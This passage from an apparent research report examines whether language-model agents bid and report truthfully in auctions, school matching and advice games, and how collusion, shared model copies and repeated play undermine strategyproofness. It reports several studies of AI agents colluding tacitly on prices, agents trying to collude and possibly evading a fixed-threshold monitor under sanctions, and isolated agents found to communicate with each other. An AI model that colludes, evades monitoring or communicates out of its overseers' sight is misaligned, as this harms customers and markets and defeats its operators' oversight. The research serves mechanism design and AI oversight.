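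The proposed solution gives the monitor a menu with one set of rewards for each bias it might report. Each set exactly cancels the reported bias, but also rewards two extreme actions well outside the normal range. The agent takes an extreme action only if the monitor has misreported its bias. The monitor dislikes the extremes more than it values getting its way, so it reports truthfully. The user needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

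The solution works only if the monitor makes no mistakes. If that upper limit is 0.1, the higher extreme action must be above about 1.56, even though the right amount never exceeds 1. If the monitor underestimated the agent's bias by 0.05 by mistake, the agent would take that extreme action 5 percent of the time. Gavan and Penta's safety requirement is that the result stay acceptable when a participant deviates for any reason, so it would rule out the menu unless the user could accept the extreme actions.

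## Whether language-model agents report truthfully when it pays

The safety argument's fourth premise is that agents respond to the incentives a mechanism gives them. People often don't, even when telling the truth is their best option. *Engineering Simplicity* cites research by Alex Rees-Jones on the National Resident Matching Program, which uses a form of deferred acceptance to match new American doctors with hospitals. In that research, some applicants submitted rankings that contradicted their preferences, although the stakes were high and the rules well known.

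Laboratory results are similar. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites a review in which 30 to 70 percent of people were truthful under deferred acceptance. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-price experiment in which 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent equal to it and 6 percent below it.

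### Obvious strategyproofness

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategyproofness, the stricter standard that Guo recommends, to account for how hard it is to see that reporting truthfully is best. It requires that wherever a participant might first depart from truthful play, the worst result of continuing truthfully is at least as good as the best result of departing.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a bidder values an item at $30. The worst result of bidding $30 is a profit of zero, while the best result of bidding $25 is to win the item for nothing and make $30. Bidding $25 is never better than bidding $30 against the same rival bids, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

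In a clock auction, the price rises in steps, and at each price every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or leave. Truthful play here means staying until the price reaches $30.

- At a price of $20, leaving earns exactly zero. Staying, with a plan to leave at $30, can't earn less than that.
- At a price of $30, leaving earns zero. Staying longer can't earn more than that.

The clock auction is therefore obviously strategyproof, although truthful bidders get the same result in both auctions. People also bid more accurately in it. Shah and colleagues reconstructed human bids from published experiments and found that the average error, as a share of the average correct bid, was 9.3 percent in sealed auctions, 5.8 percent in clock auctions that hid rivals' exits and 3.5 percent in clock auctions that showed them. Li's standard may not explain the whole improvement. An experiment that separated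 the features of a clock auction found that seeing the price rise and learning when rivals left both helped, while making the decision in steps had no significant additional effect.

### Sealed bids and clocks with language models

*Engineering Simplicity*, published in September 2026, repeats this comparison with four language models. In each auction, three copies of a model received random whole-dollar values from $0 to $49. The prompt explained the rules and asked for a short plan before each decision. The clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders didn't learn when their rivals left.

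| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average, whereas people usually bid too much. These averages understate the errors because bids that are too high partly cancel out bids that are too low. Claude's sealed bids typically differed from its value by about $2, four times the average in the table.

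Even the largest of these errors costs the bidder little. If both rivals bid their values, a bidder with a value of $30 earns $3.75 on average by bidding truthfully. Bidding $5.30 too low, as Gemma did on average, reduces those earnings by about 31 cents.

The models' plans suggest why they bid too little. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o bid much the same way whatever the payment rule. On average, it bid 82 percent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 percent in both second-price auctions and third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids vary much more, from two-thirds of the value in first-price auctions to the full value in second-price auctions and twice the value in third-price auctions.

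The researchers also tested an obviously strategyproof version of deferred acceptance, which exists only for some patterns of school priorities. Pupils say whether a particular school is their favourite among those left, rather than submitting a full ranking. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors in nearly 200 decisions each, while Gemma made errors in 1.4 percent and Claude in 8.2 percent. These rates aren't comparable with error rates for full rankings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the step-by-step version helped.

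### Explanations that help and prompts that hurt

Operators can't always replace a sealed-bid auction with a clock auction, but they can change the explanation that comes with it. The safety explanation for auctions was that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price the bidder pays. For school matching, it was that a rejection only sends the application on to the next school. Another prompt described the possible outcomes of winning and losing, or of acceptance and rejection. Others asked the model to think about its opponents or to plan ahead.

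| Text added to the rules | Average distance of bids from value | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Why the truth is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| What will the others do? | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| What do the others think you will do? | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| Where would you apply after one rejection? | Not tested | 7.8% |

Neither mechanism gives an agent any reason to predict its rivals. Prompts to predict them may have encouraged the models to look for a strategy when none was needed. One prompt about opponents did reduce the average bidding error, from $3.16 to $2.13. In it, the models were told that all bidders were rational and were asked which strategy the bidders would all settle on.

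The evidence on auction prompts is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers tested 20 prompts, and after a correction for the number of tests, the improvements from the two helpful explanations fall just short of statistical significance. The increase from $3.16 to $3.87 when models considered what others thought of them could easily be due to chance.

The models' stated reasons did not improve along with their bids. None of the 600 plans they wrote after reading the safety explanation for auctions repeated its main point. Prompting models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent, but the average error fell only slightly, from $3.24 to $3.07.

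The plans were still accurate about what the model would do. When a plan named an amount, that amount's correlation with the actual bid was at least 0.97 for every model. An overseer could therefore use a plan to predict a bid, but shouldn't treat a more sophisticated explanation as evidence that the agent will bid better.

### Stronger models and a misleading description

The researchers chose older models that made enough mistakes to study. In an appendix, they report on four stronger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. Under the standard rules, these models' reports differed from their true values by only 3 cents on average, so there was nothing left for the helpful explanations to improve.

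A different description of the same auction brought large errors back. It defined a bidder's "price to win" as the highest bid by any other player, and stated that bidders would pay this price if they bid more. Economists designed such descriptions to help people see that truthful bidding is safe. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their exact values, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70. Many of Sonnet's plans wrongly assumed a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format.

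A proof of strategyproofness applies to both descriptions, because they define the same payments. An operator who wants truthful bids therefore has to test the exact wording with the models that will read it. This problem is separate from the prompt-dependent preferences discussed in the previous section, since Sonnet's value for the item was fixed and stated in its prompt.

Results can also differ between models from the same developer. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two of Meta's Llama models in a second-price auction with three bidders. Llama 4 Scout, with a value of 90, bid 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value in only one of 30 trials, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100.

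Both models won the item every time, so an auditor who checked only whether the right bidder won would have seen no difference. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that upgrading the model could change how a company's agents respond to incentives, without any sign of this in the protocol.

However, the 3.3 percent figure makes Llama 3.1 8B look worse than it was. The next-highest value was 65, and the winner's bid doesn't affect the price, so these false bids probably cost the agent nothing. But if a rival valued the item at 80, an agent that valued it at 90 and bid 75 would lose it.

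Some failures are procedural rather than strategic. In tests by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini correctly stated the best strategy for a clock auction but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids. An operator who chose a clock auction because people find it easier to understand would have had no working auction with this agent.

### Matching markets

Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places, and each knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, matching rule, set of preferences and description of the market.

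In two markets taken from an earlier experiment with people, the agents ranked their options truthfully 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, while people did so about 55 percent of the time. Under a mechanism in which agents choose in a random order, which is also strategyproof, they were truthful at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 percent for people in other studies.

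Truth-telling did not consistently follow strategyproofness, though. Two other rules show this:

- **Top trading cycles** lets applicants trade their priorities at different schools or employers. It is strategyproof for applicants.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance** sets aside some priorities that would not help the applicants who hold them, so that others can get better places. Applicants can sometimes gain by lying.

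GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles, as the theory predicts, but Gemini was generally more truthful under the rule that applicants can manipulate. Gemini's truth-telling rate under top trading cycles was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, so it often misreported when it could gain nothing by doing so. Describing the market as a job market instead of a school market lowered average truth-telling by about 4 percentage points, although the preferences and rules were the same.

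Under Boston's old school-assignment rule, the agents often lied, and those that did usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got if everyone had been truthful. Lying was less successful under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. It often left the agent worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped.

The agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They had presumably learned about these well-known mechanisms from their training data. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their mechanisms so that future models can learn from them. Because the agents may have relied on prior knowledge, a high rate of truth-telling under deferred acceptance is weak evidence that they would report truthfully to an unfamiliar mechanism, such as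 an auction run by a neural network. An agent may have to work out the best report itself in such a mechanism, and the proof that truthful reporting is best may be a computation that no text describes.

### Telling the truth when lying pays

Agents can also be more truthful than is in their interest. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o bid on average 82 percent of what the item was worth to it, when bidding two-thirds would have been most profitable. Against two rivals that also bid 82 percent, bidding 82 percent rather than two-thirds lowers the agent's expected profit by about 18 percent.

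GPT-4o bid almost the same share of its value when bidding truthfully was best, so a fixed habit explains both of these results better than honesty does. GPT-5-mini behaved very differently in tests where Shah and colleagues told every bidder to maximise its expected profit. In second-price auctions it bid truthfully, with an average deviation from the best bid of 0.2 percent. In first-price auctions it understated its value by a third, and its average deviation was 0.1 percent.

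GPT-5-mini's behavior in these simple auctions therefore fits the fourth premise well. Whether it bid truthfully depended entirely on the payment rule, as the safety argument assumes, so a designer who relied on it to bid truthfully in a first-price auction would have been wrong.

**Advice without payments.** *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, in a game with no truthful mechanism. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a decision-maker, who wants to choose that number. The adviser wants the choice to be higher than the number by a known amount, such as 0.12.

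In equilibrium the adviser can't reveal the exact number, because the decision-maker would expect it to exaggerate. With a difference of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, which indicate whether the number is above or below 0.26. The models revealed far more than this, typically stating the true number plus the difference, for example 0.62 when the true number was 0.50. Anyone who knew this could subtract 0.12 to recover the true number. Telling the models that honesty was important made almost no difference to their reports.

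This is poor evidence that the models gave up any gain to be honest. The researchers scored the messages with a decision-maker that had learned how each model's messages related to the truth. Against that decision-maker, an adviser that reveals everything has a squared-error loss of 0.12², or about 0.014, while one that follows the two-message equilibrium has an average loss of about 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues themselves point out that vagueness would not have helped the models here.

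The messages weren't honest in the ordinary sense either. A decision-maker who took 0.62 literally would choose exactly what the adviser wanted. The message therefore misleads only a decision-maker who doesn't know the adviser's bias.

Models differ widely in how readily they pursue their own gain when tests measure their actions rather than their reports. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the option that was best for both sides together 98 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A certificate that assumes self-interest would misdescribe Claude, although it might still help protect against Grok.

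### Whether training on reward would help

Agents should get better at finding the most profitable report, because they earn more when they find it. Under a strategyproof mechanism, this would correct the older models' underbidding, since no report earns more than the truthful one. Under other rules, it would lead agents to stop reporting truthfully whenever doing so reduces their profit.

The incentive to learn may be much stronger in the second case. Take a bidder with a value of $30 and two rivals, as before. In a second-price auction, an agent that bids $5.30 too little can gain about 31 cents per auction by learning to bid truthfully. In a first-price auction where the rivals bid two-thirds of their values, a truthful agent can gain $3.75 per auction, about 12 times as much, by learning to misreport its value as $20. Profits also vary widely between auctions, so an agent would need many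 more auctions to detect a difference of 31 cents than one of $3.75.

Showing an agent its past results is not a substitute for training it. Shah and colleagues ran repeated sealed-bid auctions with the outcomes of earlier rounds included in the prompt, and found no meaningful learning. Their experiment did not change the model itself, whereas reinforcement learning would adjust it after each result.

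In a 2024 simulation cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan used reinforcement learning to train agents simpler than language models in the same kind of advice game. The agents tended to reveal less as the conflict of interest grew. They had no prior training to be helpful or honest, so a language model might change more slowly or keep some of its earlier habits.

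Stronger language models may need little training to reach the same point. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in at least 84 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in at least 65 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. None of the models used this strategy without the hint, but doing so would have lowered their payoff in that experiment. The researchers propose to test what the models do when vagueness raises their payoff.

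## Collusion, copies and repeated play

The earlier sections' measures of the gain from lying all change one participant's report and hold the others fixed. A certificate based on such a measure therefore applies in practice only if agents deviate alone and in one game, which is the safety argument's fifth premise.

Suppose a VCG auction sells two items. Bidder 1 values the pair at 1 and has no use for a single item. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one item, don't mind which, and value it at 0.2. The table shows what happens if bidders 2 and 3 exaggerate their values.

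| Reports | Winners | Bidder 1's profit | Bidder 2's profit | Bidder 3's profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.2 | Bidder 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bidder 2 reports 1, bidder 3 reports 0.2 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both report 1 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bidder 2's VCG price is the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which appears to be zero when bidders 2 and 3 both claim 1. The others would get a total reported value of 1 without bidder 2, and they still get 1 with it, because bidder 3 wins an item. The same applies to bidder 3, so both win for free. The total true value of the allocation falls from 1 to 0.4.

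The auction is still strategyproof, because bidder 2 loses 0.6 if it exaggerates alone. But once bidder 3 exaggerates, bidder 2 earns 0.2 whether it reports 1 or 0.2, so neither gains by leaving the deal. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the same example with two spectrum licences worth billions of dollars. They list this weakness as one reason sellers rarely use VCG for several items.

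A mechanism is group-strategyproof if no group can misreport in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. VCG is not group-strategyproof here.

### One bidder with two names

An owner with two accounts can collude without a partner. Suppose a single bidder replaces bidders 2 and 3 and values either item at 0.2 and the pair at 0.4. Under its own name, it loses to bidder 1. If it bids 1 for one item from each of two accounts, it wins both items, pays nothing and gains 0.4.

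Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a mechanism false-name-proof if every participant does best by reporting truthfully under one name, whatever the others report. They show that a mechanism can have either this property or group-strategyproofness without the other:

- A seller offers one item at a fixed price and picks the buyer at random from everyone who claims to value it more. No group gains by lying, but a bidder with two names and one rival raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3.
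- In a VCG auction of two items, one bidder values them at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. Extra names don't help either bidder. But if each claims to want only its favourite, the price each pays falls from 8 to 0.

An owner who uses false names without knowing the competition can lose money. Suppose another bidder in the opening auction values one item at 0.9. The owner's two accounts still win with bids of 1, but each now pays 0.9, and the owner loses 1.4.

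In VCG, bidders never gain by using false names if all bidders treat the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never lowers their demand for another. Bidder 1 breaks this condition by wanting only the pair. If it valued each item separately at 0.5, the exaggerating bidders would pay 0.5 each and lose 0.3. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if even one bidder breaks the condition, the weakness returns for some values of the other bidders. A milder condition, that each bidder values additional items less and less, is not enough, and *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a counterexample.

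A designer can require an auction to be false-name-proof, but this greatly limits the efficiency it can guarantee. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no such auction for bundles of items is always efficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a stronger result that, under certain conditions, an auction with *m* items can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best total value, or one fifth for nine items.

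Yokoo and colleagues considered bidders who use extra email addresses to enter an auction more than once. A company that runs thousands of copies of an agent could enter thousands of times, unless the auction's operator ties every account to a verified owner.

### How truthful rules can help a cartel

According to *Bidder collusion* (2006), collusion is probably the most serious practical threat to an auction's revenue. Making an auction strategyproof can worsen this threat.

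Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 and meet in an auction every day. If they compete, the price is 1 and neither makes a profit. They could instead take turns bidding 0.

In a second-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is bids 1 and pays nothing. Outbidding it would cost the other bidder at least 1, so even an agent that cares only about today's profit has no reason to break the deal.

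In a first-price auction, the day's winner has to bid close to zero to benefit from the deal. Its partner can then bid slightly more and take a profit of almost 1. Suppose this ends the arrangement for good, and that each bidder values a profit tomorrow at δ times the same profit today. Staying loyal brings a profit of about 1 every second day from tomorrow, which is worth

δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ/(1 − δ²).

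This exceeds 1 only if δ is above about 0.62, so less patient bidders will cheat. Switching from first-price to second-price rules removes a lone bidder's gain from lying, but it also removes the temptation to cheat that would have broken up the cartel.

### Copies of one model

Verifying owners doesn't make their agents independent. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 in the opening auction belong to different companies that use the same model with the same instructions. The two agents face identical situations, so they will probably make the same bid without communicating or agreeing to do so.

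In the standard test, bidder 2 exaggerates while bidder 3 stays truthful, and bidder 2 loses 0.6. If the copies always act alike, that case never arises. Either both tell the truth and earn nothing, or both exaggerate and earn 0.2 each.

Partial correlation can be enough to make exaggerating profitable. If *c* is the probability that bidder 3 exaggerates given that bidder 2 does, bidder 2's expected profit from exaggerating is 0.2*c* − 0.6(1 − *c*), which is positive when *c* is above 0.75. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since bidder 2's bid doesn't cause bidder 3's.

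However, the developer's choice of model affects both bids. Suppose a developer tests a truthful version and an exaggerating version by having each play both bidders, and keeps the more profitable one. The developer will keep the exaggerating version, even if no agent considered what its copies would do.

To cover copies of the same model, a certifier has to calculate the gain when all of them change their reports together. That requires knowing which participants share a model, which their owners may not disclose. Safe implementation, which keeps results acceptable when up to *k* participants deviate, would need a *k* at least as large as the number of copies. Agents may also coordinate deliberately when their operators believe they can't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents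 had found a way to communicate.

### What differential privacy guarantees for groups

Strategyproofness does not generally protect against collusion, but differential privacy does. If changing one report can multiply a participant's expected utility by at most e^ε, then changing *k* reports one after another can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). Pai and Roth therefore conclude that each member of a coalition of *k* participants can gain at most about 2*k*ε, when utilities run from 0 to 1 and *k*ε is small. The same bound applies to one owner who controls *k* of the reports.

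The bound weakens quickly as the group grows. For ε = 0.01, a single agent can gain at most 0.02 by lying, but the bound for a coalition of 50 is 1, which guarantees nothing because no utility exceeds 1.

A more careful calculation gives a somewhat tighter bound. Let *T* be a member's expected utility if the group is truthful and *L* its expected utility if the group lies. Privacy ensures that *T* is at least e^(−*k*ε) · *L*, and *L* is at most 1, so the gain from lying, *L* − *T*, is at most 1 − e^(−*k*ε). This bound is about 0.39 for the coalition of 50 and about 0.95 for a coalition of 300.

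A designer can cover larger groups by lowering ε, but this requires more noise. Limiting the gain of 50 colluders to 0.02 each requires an ε of 0.0002. For the earlier software seller with a million buyers, this ε would raise the revenue shortfall from about 140 to about 69,000, ignoring constant factors. The exactly truthful alternative would then earn far more.

Copies could form much larger groups. If Robinhood's roughly 150,000 trading-agent accounts all ran on one model, limiting each account's gain to 0.01 would require an ε of about 0.00000003.

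### Many rounds

A bound of 0.001 per round still allows a total gain of 10 over 10,000 rounds, which is ten times an agent's maximum profit in a single round if that maximum is 1.

Multiplying the bound by the number of rounds is valid only if a report in one round doesn't affect the others. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction every day for ten days. One bidder values each day's item at 0.8, and its rival always bids 0.3. The first day has no minimum price, but on the other nine days the minimum is 90 percent of the bidder's first-day bid.

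- If the bidder bids 0.8 on the first day, it pays 0.3 and makes a profit of 0.5. It then faces a minimum price of 0.72 and makes 0.08 on each of the other days, for a total of 1.22.
- If it bids 0.31 on the first day, it still wins and pays 0.3. The minimum price is then 0.279, so it never has to pay more than 0.3, and its total profit is 5.

The bidder gains 3.78 by lying once, although each day's auction is strategyproof on its own. Ten certificates of ε = 0 would all be correct, and their ε values would sum to zero.

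### Truthful mechanisms joined together

Rules that are each truthful on their own can also reward lying when an agent uses them at the same time. Suppose two sellers hold second-price auctions for identical items. A buyer needs only one, worth 0.8 to it, and the highest rival bids are 0.5 in the first auction and 0.3 in the second. If the buyer bids 0.8 in both, it wins two items, pays 0.8 in total and makes no profit. If it pretends to have no interest in the first auction, it wins only the second item, pays 0.3 and makes 0.5.

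Selling both items in one VCG auction would solve this problem, because the buyer could report that a second item is worth nothing to it. But the sellers would have to agree to a joint auction, and neither seller's certificate would show that one is needed.

Differentially private mechanisms combine more predictably. Pai and Roth explain that if two mechanisms are each ε-private, any result calculated from their two outputs is 2ε-private. An agent whose utility from the combined result lies between 0 and 1 can therefore gain at most 4ε by lying. This limit also applies when a seller uses noisy results from one sale to calculate the price in another. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.04 for two mechanisms, compared with 0.02 for one. It grows with each added mechanism, but the designer knows it in advance.

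### A bound on the whole run

For some repeated mechanisms, a designer can bound the total gain directly. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) does this for agents that train a shared model without a central server. At each step, every agent uses its own data to calculate how its copy of the model should change (the gradient). It then updates its copy and exchanges the result with its neighbours.

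An agent can exaggerate its gradients to pull the model towards its own data. In one of the paper's examples, the agents want to estimate an average. If one of five agents multiplies all its gradients by six, its squared error eventually falls to a quarter of what it would have been, while the group's average error rises.

To discourage this, Chen and Wang require payments between neighbours after each step. In each pair, the neighbour whose parameters changed course more sharply pays the other in proportion to the difference. The payments always balance, so the system needs no subsidy.

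The ε in their theorem limits the agent's total gain over the whole run, even if the run never ends. Under the payment rule, the profitable distortion at step *t* shrinks in proportion to (*t* + 1)^(−*r*), and the size of each training step shrinks in proportion to (*t* + 1)^(−*v*). The effect of a distortion therefore shrinks in proportion to (*t* + 1)^(−(*v* + *r*)). If *v* + *r* is greater than 1, the total effect over all steps is finite. Chen and Wang used *v* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.51 in an experiment, which keeps the sum of (*t* + 1)^(−(*v* + *r*)) over all steps below about 18. If the distortion and step size stayed constant, the total effect would grow without limit.

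The theorem covers only one deviating agent, because it assumes that all others are truthful. It also allows only two kinds of manipulation, exaggerating gradients and adding random noise, and excludes agents that want to sabotage the training. A smaller ε requires larger payments.

Chen and Wang's experiments went slightly further by letting two agents in a ring of five manipulate their gradients. Large enough payments made truthfulness the most profitable choice for the two. Collusion between neighbours could be harder to deter, since anything one pays the other stays within the coalition.

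### Experiments with language models

Several recent experiments test whether language models collude when collusion is profitable. They show that models can coordinate without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. The experiments use markets in which firms choose prices or quantities, so they don't measure how often agents would collude in a VCG auction.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. They varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

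| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Repetition mattered, since short-sighted agents didn't collude at all. The patient agents often explained their prices as avoiding a price war. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made little difference to the final price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

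Collusion doesn't require an advanced model. In the experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters was enough. The agents initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level, and had 300 periods to move away from it.

**Same model or different models.** Copies of the same model might collude more easily because each can predict how the others will respond. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* by placing the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

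A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while its rivals charged the monopoly price of 2.05 would have raised its profit in that period from 0.20 to 0.34. Despite this incentive to undercut, four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers, four copies of Gemini captured 72 percent, and four copies of DeepSeek captured 24 percent. Copies of GPT captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

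On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets of copies. The market with all four models was significantly less collusive, but adding Gemini to another model's market tended to increase collusion. Which models were in the market therefore mattered more than whether all the sellers used the same one. Lee's prompts didn't tell the agents which models their rivals used, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it knew it was facing copies of itself.

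**Bans and sanctions.** Pierucci and colleagues proposed governing agents through public rules and sanctions. They tested the idea in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sold two products and could collude by taking one product each. The study used three models, arranged in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

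| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 50.0% |
| A written ban on collusion in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Automatic monitoring, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5 Mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion in their pricing game. An operator can't assume a ban that works in one market will work in another.

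Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairs, though the agents still tried to collude. The system intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, which ranged from 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Without sanctions, pairs of copies colluded slightly less than mixed pairs, with average scores of 2.98 and 3.22 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The reduction may look larger than it was, because the monitor checked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion. If both firms had cut their output of both products equally, prices would have risen, but the collusion score would have stayed low. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay within the monitor's fixed thresholds, and propose testing the system against agents that try to evade it.
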